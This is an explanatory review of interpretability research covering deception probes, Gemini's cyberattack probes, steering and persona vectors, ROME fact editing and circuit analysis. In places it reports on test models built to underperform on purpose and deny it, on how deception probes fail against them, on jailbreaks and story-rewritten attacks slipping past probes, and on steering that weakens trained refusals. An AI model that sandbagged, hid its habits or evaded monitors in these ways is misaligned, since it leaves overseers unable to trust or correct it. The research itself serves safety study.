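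Even a 73% detection rate may be less useful than it sounds. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, the probe catches 73 of the 100 deceptive replies in a sample of 100,000, but also flags about 1,000 honest ones.

Results on other datasets were worse. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model, and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. The mean AUROC was 0.689. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe, it was 0.374, so honest replies tended to score as more deceptive than lies. Yet probes trained on examples from the test distribution reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The model's activations therefore did contain the information needed to detect deception in those sets, and the difficulty was finding the right direction without examples from the test distribution.

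They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised the mean AUROC to 0.797, but they used the test results to choose it, so this figure is an upper bound.

It is also unclear what these probes detect. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, checked the answers that Gemma 3 models gave when told to lie about simple facts. In 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly anyway, and the probe flagged these just as reliably as real lies. It may have detected an intention to deceive or, equally, the instruction to lie, and the two are hard to separate with training data of this kind.

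Kumar found an AUROC of at least 0.998 on test data from the probe's own dataset, but 0.147 to 0.874 across different types of deception. Asking the largest model to write like a pirate or a poet reduced the probe to chance performance. Training on four such styles repaired this second failure, and the probe then averaged 0.983 on four others. Kumar is a single independent author who tested one model family, but the pattern agrees with the other results.

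One likely reason is that many directions separate the same training examples. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed directions, as in amnesic probing, and found between 20 and nearly 100 that distinguished deceptive arguments from non-deceptive ones, depending on the model. Good performance on familiar data doesn't show which of these directions will work on other kinds of data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, two probes were both perfect on held-out examples of the familiar kind, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same trials of another kind.

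Safety researchers worry most about a model that has learned in training to lie, with no instruction to do so. Cooney and colleagues built 13 test models with hidden habits, such as underperforming on mathematics questions in English, which the models denied when asked. The 2025 probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the failure came from the threshold for labelling a reply a lie. The probe also performed at chance when the researchers only prompted a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, so training was not the only cause.

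A language model that read the test models' written reasoning did better, at 0.82. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

The correct labels are also hard to determine. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be acting by reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A model playing a liar in a story may just be following instructions. They conclude that researchers lack the confidently labelled examples of strategic deception that a proper test would need. This problem affects both the encouraging and the discouraging results.

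### Probes in Gemini

Google uses probes to detect an easier target, users' requests for help with cyberattacks, which experts can label directly (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Checking every request with a second language model can double the computing bill, whereas a probe reuses activations the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

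They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations. Their tests included prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, which combined a harmful request with whole repositories of code. An ordinary linear probe averages its score over all tokens, so it can miss a short attack in a prompt this long. If 100 tokens of an attack score +10 each and the other 899,900 score −1 each, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as if there were no attack.

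Taking the highest score instead has the opposite fault, because a few of a million harmless tokens are likely to score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise, a probe that passes each activation through a small neural network, takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens, and outputs the highest of these averages.

| Classifier | False alarms, harmless long prompts | Missed, attacks in long prompts | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, attacks rewritten as stories |
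|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.55% | 1.73% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge | 0.7% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 20.65% |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. For the last column, another model hid each attack in a story, and the selected probe missed more than 40% of the attacks.

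Kramár and colleagues also combine all their tests into one error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The selected probe's error rate was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another of their probes, at 2.50%, was also worse than Flash, although they write that it outperforms all the language models. They make a better case for using both, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. One such combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

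Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the probes do little against attackers who adapt to them.

### Steering vectors

Steering uses the same kind of direction to change what a model does. The usual recipe takes two sets of prompts or replies that differ in one property, averages the activations of each set at some layer, and subtracts:

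v = average over polite texts − average over rude texts

While the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of v to the residual stream at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

If the average polite and rude activations in the toy model are (2, 1) and (0, 2), then v = (2, −1). Adding v once to a rude activation of (0, 2) gives (2, 1), the polite average. Here v equals the probe's direction w. In real models the two usually differ, because logistic regression also accounts for how the entries of an activation vary together. The strength α needs tuning, since a small value may do nothing and a large one produces nonsense.

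Unlike probing, steering is a causal test. If adding a steering vector makes the replies more polite, later layers respond to that direction. This doesn't show that the model normally relies on that direction, because the intervention may push activations to values they never reach without it.

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) automated the construction of steering vectors for character traits. A user names a trait and briefly describes it. A language model then writes pairs of opposing instructions, and the model under study answers the same questions under both. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. The main examples were evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to invent facts, in two small open models.

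An activation's position along a trait's vector before the model began to answer helped predict how strongly the trait would appear. Training on flawed data moved models along the vectors, so the researchers could use this movement to identify troublesome training examples. Subtracting a vector from a finished model weakened the trait but could also damage general ability. Adding the vector during training worked better. The added vector already supplies the trait, so training changes the weights less in that direction, and the researchers remove the vector afterwards.

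Like the deception probe, these vectors come from contrasting instructions, so Kumar's doubt applies to them too, and they might represent being told to act evil. But the vectors also brought out the traits without any such instruction, which is better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone. However, a language model scored how evil or sycophantic the replies were, and results from two small models are limited evidence about large ones.

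In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (*Science*, 2026), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues extended the approach to hundreds of concepts. They replaced the simple subtraction with a learning algorithm that looks for the directions to which a predictor of the concept is most sensitive. The resulting vectors worked across human languages, and the researchers could combine several at once. Newer and larger models were easier to steer. Detectors built on the vectors also recognised invented facts and toxic text more accurately than language models asked to judge the output.

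The same technique can weaken the refusals that a developer has trained into a model, and the *Science* study also reports such vulnerabilities. Steering requires access to the model's activations, which anyone who downloads an open model has but users of a company's chatbot don't.

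## Locating and editing facts, 2022 to 2026

Unlike a steering vector, which works only while it is being added, a change to a model's weights is permanent. Knowing which weights hold a fact would help someone correct it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) offered a way to find those weights and a way to rewrite them. The paper was very persuasive because the two methods seemed to confirm each other, but later work showed that each was much weaker evidence for the other than it had seemed.

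### Tracing one fact

Meng and colleagues describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, "is in the city of" and Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that damages the subject with random noise. It takes three runs:

1. **Clean.** The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers save all its activations.
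2. **Corrupted.** They add noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so that the model loses track of the subject.
3. **Corrupted with one state restored.** They add the same noise, but at one layer and one token they put back the saved clean state. The later layers continue from there.

If P is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, then

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

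indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives probabilities of 0.923 and 0.001 for the first two runs on this prompt, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.4, that state's indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the total.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. States in the last layers at the final token had large indirect effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. The new finding was a second peak in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, here the end of "Needle". Restoring the state there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention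 outputs.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" (2022) concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention heads later carry the information to the end of the prompt. These locations are fairly imprecise, because researchers usually restore the MLP outputs of several adjacent layers at once, often five or ten.

### Rewriting the fact

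The editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes only the second matrix of one MLP layer. It treats this matrix, W, as a memory that returns a value for every key. The key k is the list of neuron values at the last token of the subject, and the value Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME gives its key a new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

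- Ŵ is the edited matrix.
- k\* is the subject's key, averaged over short random texts that end with its name.
- v\* is the new value. Gradient descent searches for an output of this layer that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps its continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the Needle remains a tower.
- C records how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from directions that many other keys use.
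- Λ is the gap between the new value and the old one, scaled so that the edit closes it exactly.

Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. The outputs for other keys change to the extent that those keys overlap with k\*. In a toy case, let W and C both be the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 1). The edit leaves the output for the key (0, 1) unchanged. For the key (0.6, 0.8), which might belong to a similar subject, the output moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), so an edit can also affect related subjects.

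Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts to insert. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. In GPT-2 XL this happened for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, which an edit should not affect, the original answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where the traces had peaked.

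Meng and colleagues argued that tracing had identified the right location because editing the model there worked. They took this agreement as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

### Does the traced layer matter?

This argument assumes that edits work less well where the fact isn't stored. If the trace for one fact peaks at layer 6 and the trace for another peaks at layer 18, editing layer 6 should work better for the first fact than for the second. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared them only on averages over many facts.

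They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly, and edited each fact separately at nine different layers. Their main measure was the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieved:

rewrite score = (P(after) − P(before)) / (1 − P(before))

Here P is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

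The case against tracing is slightly weaker than these figures suggest. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at the last layer. But even on paraphrased prompts, where scores varied more, the tracing effect added only 2.4 percentage points to the 27.9% that the layer explained. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

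Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model answer correctly when noise obscured the subject. Tracing helped most in the last task, but even there it explained at most another 3.2% of the variance. Choosing an early-to-middle layer without using the traces still worked better.

So the false premise is that an edit works best where the model stores the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, one possible reason: a strong enough edit to one layer may override what the other layers add to the residual stream. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) give an example in which the best possible edits at random locations worked as well as retraining the whole model. They conclude more broadly that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location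 encodes the behaviour.

Causal tracing still measures which states carry information about the subject when noise has damaged the rest. ROME does change the model's answers, whatever the reason, and it works better on average at the subject's last token, so that token still seems important. Hase and colleagues note, however, that nobody had checked this for individual facts.

Meng and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply, although Hase and colleagues thank Meng and Bau for discussing the conclusions with them. The project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* still presents successful edits as confirmation of the traced location. The original paper does contain a partial answer, the conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. This would explain a poor match between individual traces and edits within that range,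 but not why edits outside it also work well.

### When a patch misleads

A related problem affects patches that copy only part of an activation. Suppose researchers think that a direction v, of length 1, represents the city in a prompt. They can patch that direction alone from prompt A into prompt B:

patched B = B + (v·A − v·B)v

To test whether a model uses a direction v in its activations to represent a city, researchers can run it on two prompts involving different cities, A and B, and replace the component along v in the run on B with the one from A. If the answer changes to that of prompt A, they may conclude that the model uses v to represent the city. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong. The direction v may combine one direction that varies with the city but has no effect on the output with another that could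 affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it hardly varies on normal inputs. The replacement can then change the answer by activating the dormant direction, even though the model doesn't normally use that direction to represent the city.

Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for both prompts, though changing it would affect later layers. The activations are then (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. Patching either entry alone from A into B doesn't change the answer. Patching along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, turns B's activation into (0, 1). The second entry is now 1, which can change the answer even though the model uses neither entry to tell these prompts apart. Makelov and colleagues expect such weakly active directions to be common in large activation spaces.

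Methods that search for a direction by gradient descent, such as distributed alignment search, may find a combination like this because it produces the desired effect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. They still credit the examples with advancing the field.

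The toy case is valid whichever side is right about real models, so it is worth checking whether the parts of a direction have any effect on their own and whether the model would normally produce the patched activation. The same caution applies to ROME, because its new value v\* also comes from an optimisation that rewards the desired answer.

### What an edit changes

Even if the location of an edit doesn't matter, the edit may change only what the model outputs on certain prompts, not what it knows. *But is it really in Rome?*, an independent investigation on LessWrong, found that an edit placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome worked only when the prompt named the tower. When asked about Rome's sights, the model described the Colosseum, and prompts about Paris could still lead it to place the tower there. Changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's first language to English had no effect when the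 prompt identified her by one of her films.

Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged part of this in their paper. They warned that edits work in one direction, so "the Space Needle is in Seattle" and "the landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. According to the LessWrong post, they also discussed its findings in a video interview.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) turned such checks into a benchmark, RippleEdits. If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France. The edit should hold when the tower is called by another name, and the tower's height should stay the same. The leading editing methods often failed to make these related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models did worst on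 questions that chain two facts together, and that performance fell further as the chains grew longer.

By 2025 researchers also doubted the scores for the edited fact itself. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined a common scoring practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and each word is one token. If the model starts with "Pablo", the tester still feeds it "Horacio" before it predicts the next word. If the model then produces "Coppola", it gets half the marks for an answer it would not have given unaided. The older tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any later contradiction.

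In Yang and colleagues' stricter test, the model writes its own answer until it reaches a normal stopping point, and another language model judges the whole answer. They also built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary questions, and edited only answers the model had got wrong. The table gives success rates for Llama 2 7B after a single edit. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads a change over several layers, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning. MEND trains a second network to predict weight changes, while WISE and GRACE add new components to the model.

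| Method | CounterFact, older test | CounterFact, stricter test | QAEdit, older test | QAEdit, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.6% | 83.6% | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 99.7% | 79.7% | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| FT-M | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 61.1% |
| MEND | 99.7% | 47.8% | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE | 99.9% | 52.1% | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 1.3% | 98.3% | 1.2% |

The average on QAEdit under the stricter test is 38.5%, but very low scores for GRACE and WISE pull it down. With these two methods, the edited model often gave the right answer and then continued with something false. That is a failure for the user, but a different one from never having learned the fact. ROME kept more of its success than most methods, though FT-M, which doesn't rely on a theory of where facts are stored, did slightly better here. On Llama 3 8B, ROME did better on QAEdit, with 69.1% to FT-M's 56.0%.

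Real use would require many edits to the same model. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate in the stricter test fell to about 10%. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli had traced some earlier collapses of edited models to irregularities in ROME's code. Yang and colleagues used a corrected version, so those irregularities are unlikely to explain their results.

The text before a prompt also affects whether an edit works. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts an edit as successful only if the model's output contains the new answer and not the old one. MEMIT succeeded in 90.9% of cases when nothing preceded the prompt, but in only 46.4% when the preceding text mentioned the old answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) also tested negated questions, where the new answer should no longer be the natural response. It concludes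 that most of the apparent success of editing comes from shortcuts that push the model towards a particular output.

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that the ranking of editing methods changed with the metric and with the number of facts edited at once. They also found that searching the output for the right words, as several recent benchmarks do, tended to count wrong answers as correct.

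Some researchers have adopted the stricter approach. *EtCon* (2025), which proposes a new editing method, asks the model to reason step by step and has another model judge its full answer. Others still use the older benchmarks. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), for example, uses CounterFact among others. People who only want to edit can now skip causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, does so by applying ROME at the default layer in a software package.

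## Induction heads and the indirect-object circuit, 2021 to 2026

Causal tracing and ROME deal with where a model stores a fact. Circuit analysis has the more ambitious aim of explaining a whole behaviour. Its two best-known results are the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, and a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. Much of both mechanisms has held up in later tests, but those tests have narrowed the conclusions researchers drew from them.

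### How an induction head works

Suppose a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later returns to "The cat". A reasonable guess for the next word is "sat". More generally, after a sequence A B … A, an induction head makes B more likely. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers:

1. At the first "sat", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds information about "cat" to the residual stream. The stream at "sat" now records which token came before it.
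2. At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer computes a query from the current token. This query best matches the key at "sat", because that key contains the information from step 1.
3. The induction head therefore attends to "sat" and copies it, which raises the logit of "sat" as the next token.

Step 2 depends on the result of step 1, so a one-layer model cannot do this. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data, so it differs from a memorised table of which word follows which.

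In such small models, researchers can read the mechanism from the weights, because a head's matrices combine into two products. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) summarises the method. The query-key product, W_Q W_Kᵀ, determines where the head attends, and the value-output product, W_V W_O, determines what the head writes if it attends there. In an induction head, the first matches tokens and the second copies them.

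### From copying to in-context learning

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a prompt. They suggested that induction heads in large models also match text that is similar but not identical. If a prompt contained A\* B\* and later A, which resembles A\*, the model would predict something that resembles B\*. Such heads might then continue a list of translations as well as repeat a phrase.

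Their measure was simple:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The loss is −ln(the probability the model gave the actual next token), averaged over many texts. If the loss falls from 2.8 early in a text to 2.4 late in it, the score is −0.4, and the right token is typically about 1.5 times as probable late as early. The test for induction heads was to feed the models a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. A head counted as an induction head if it attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised that token's logit.

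"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) studied 34 transformers during training and included more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and most of the in-context learning appeared in the same period. Changing the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later shifted the improvement in in-context learning to match. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The paper also describes heads that both copied random tokens and did more abstract matching.

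For large models, the main evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning is that the two appear at the same time in training. Both may have a common cause, or something else that formed in the same period may be responsible, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged. They could explain small attention-only models from their weights and confirm the explanation by ablation, but many layers and MLPs make this much harder. They rated the evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large ones.

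### A different set of heads

A rival explanation of in-context learning appeared in 2023. Some heads carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this vector to the activations can make the model do the task without examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

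Function-vector heads were found by first averaging each head's output over prompts that contained ten correct examples of a task. The answers in the examples were then shuffled so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and each head's output was replaced, one head at a time, with its saved average. A head scored highly if this made the model more likely to give the correct answer.

In 7 of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction score and function-vector score, and in the other 5 the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score. An experiment that removes "induction heads" may therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

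Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing the top induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then doing the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads still hurt it considerably. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

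Most of the disagreement with the earlier work comes from differences in how in-context learning was measured. When Yin and Steinhardt used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had distinguished this measure from few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples, and had deliberately chosen the loss measure. They noted that the two correlate on average, and many researchers came to treat induction heads as the main mechanism of few-shot learning too, a view that later needed revising.

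Induction heads may still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no change in the other direction. They suggest that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training, which they did not do.

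Induction heads also remain important for some tasks in fairly large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero in models predicting synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. This is causal evidence beyond the smallest models, but the task is arguably close to the matching and copying that researchers use to define these heads.

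### Choosing between Mary and John

Induction heads turned up in an unexpected role when Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes this sentence:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule that gives this answer is to list the names so far, cross out any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

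*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model. The two figures probably measure different things. The 99.3% figure comes from comparing only the two names, and a model can rank "Mary" above "John" but still rank some other word above both.

The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, each only at particular token positions, which amounts to 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

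| Class of head | Number | Attends from | Attends to | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Marks the name as repeated and gives its earlier position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Provides the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | "to" | second "John" | Reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
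| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Copies the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

At the second "John", an induction head would normally promote "went", the word that followed the first "John". Here, later heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads move this pointer to the final "to", where it changes the queries of the name movers. The name movers then attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", which they copy. The purpose of the negative heads is unclear. Wang and colleagues speculate that they reduce the model's loss when it is wrong by making it less confident.

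The S-inhibition heads carry two kinds of information, the name to avoid and the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated these by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, and found that a simple sum roughly described the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, except that "name" is 0 if the signal refers to an unrelated name. Reversing only the position gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". This supports the description of what these heads do, although Wang and colleagues derived the formula from the same six measurements it summarises.

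### Path patching and backup heads

Ordinary patching would not have revealed this order of events. If researchers change one head, every later component may react, and the effect on the answer doesn't show which of them received the information directly. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which isolates the direct connection between a sender and a receiver:

1. Run the original prompt and a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Save the activations from both.
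2. Run the original prompt again, but give the sender head its output from the three-name version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs and let the MLPs recompute. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded value, and let everything after it compute normally. The change in the logit difference measures how much the connection matters.

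"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backward from the final logits. It first identified the heads that directly affect the logits, which are the name movers and negative name movers. It then found the S-inhibition heads, which affect the name movers' queries, and from there worked back to the heads that detect the repeated name.

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to copy the name, and one of the negative name movers had started to favour the correct answer. They classed eight of the substitutes as backup name movers, using a cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight had closely resembled name movers before the ablation.

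They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but did not test this.

### Scoring the circuit

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with that head's average output on three-name prompts. The averages preserve what these sentences have in common, including that a name should come next, but remove which name is repeated. Faithfulness is then

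faithfulness = average logit difference of the circuit / average logit difference of the full model

The full model's logit difference is 3.56 and the circuit's is 3.10, so the circuit scores 3.10/3.56, or 87%. This test leaves all the MLPs in place. The model cannot do the task when every MLP after the first is ablated, so the 26 heads alone do not account for the 87%.

A high faithfulness score is also easier to get than it looks. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so by this measure it was more faithful than their 26-head circuit.

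Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should affect both equally. The effects matched when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads, and on these tests the larger circuit did clearly better than the simpler one. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, nearly all of the original 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

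Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Replace outputs with those from one other prompt instead of an average | Lower |
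| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that begin with "John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John" | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Much higher |

The last change, to the order of averaging and dividing, can greatly alter the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.1/2.25 = 93%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. Prompts on which the full model barely prefers either name can produce very large percentages, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands.

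These outliers reflect the formula more than the circuit. But even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit therefore reproduces the model's behaviour on average but fails on many individual sentences.

Some of the choices have a right answer. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis is about specific connections at specific positions, so the test that ablates at that level of detail represents it best, and Miller and colleagues find it worrying that this was the test with a median well over 100%. Other choices depend on the question being asked. Setting the outside heads to zero also removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must work that out itself to pass. Replacing their outputs with averages supplies that information, so the circuit doesn't have to. The 87% is therefore a score for one circuit under one test. Miller and colleagues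 compared seven earlier studies, and no two used the same method.

### Finding circuits automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. ACDC starts at the model's output and works backwards through the connections between heads and MLPs. For each connection, it substitutes the activation from an altered prompt and measures how much the model's output probabilities differ from the original ones. If the substitution increases that difference by less than a threshold chosen by the researcher, ACDC permanently deletes the connection, so a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

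One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the resulting circuit included all five types of component they had described. On the Mary-and-John task, every head in the circuit that Conmy and colleagues display is also in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

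Conmy and colleagues also state that ACDC is not robust. Its results depended strongly on the altered prompts and on the measure of change. On the Mary-and-John task, for example, ACDC did worse when it used the logit difference, the measure Wang and colleagues had used to find the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits were therefore known, and it did badly on both. Miller and colleagues traced this to errors in the reference circuits, one of which included a connection that carries only token positions. Positions are the same in the original and altered prompts, so patching between prompts has no effect on them and gave ACDC no basis for keeping the connection. When Miller and colleagues revised the reference circuits to fit this kind of patching, ACDC and two competing methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

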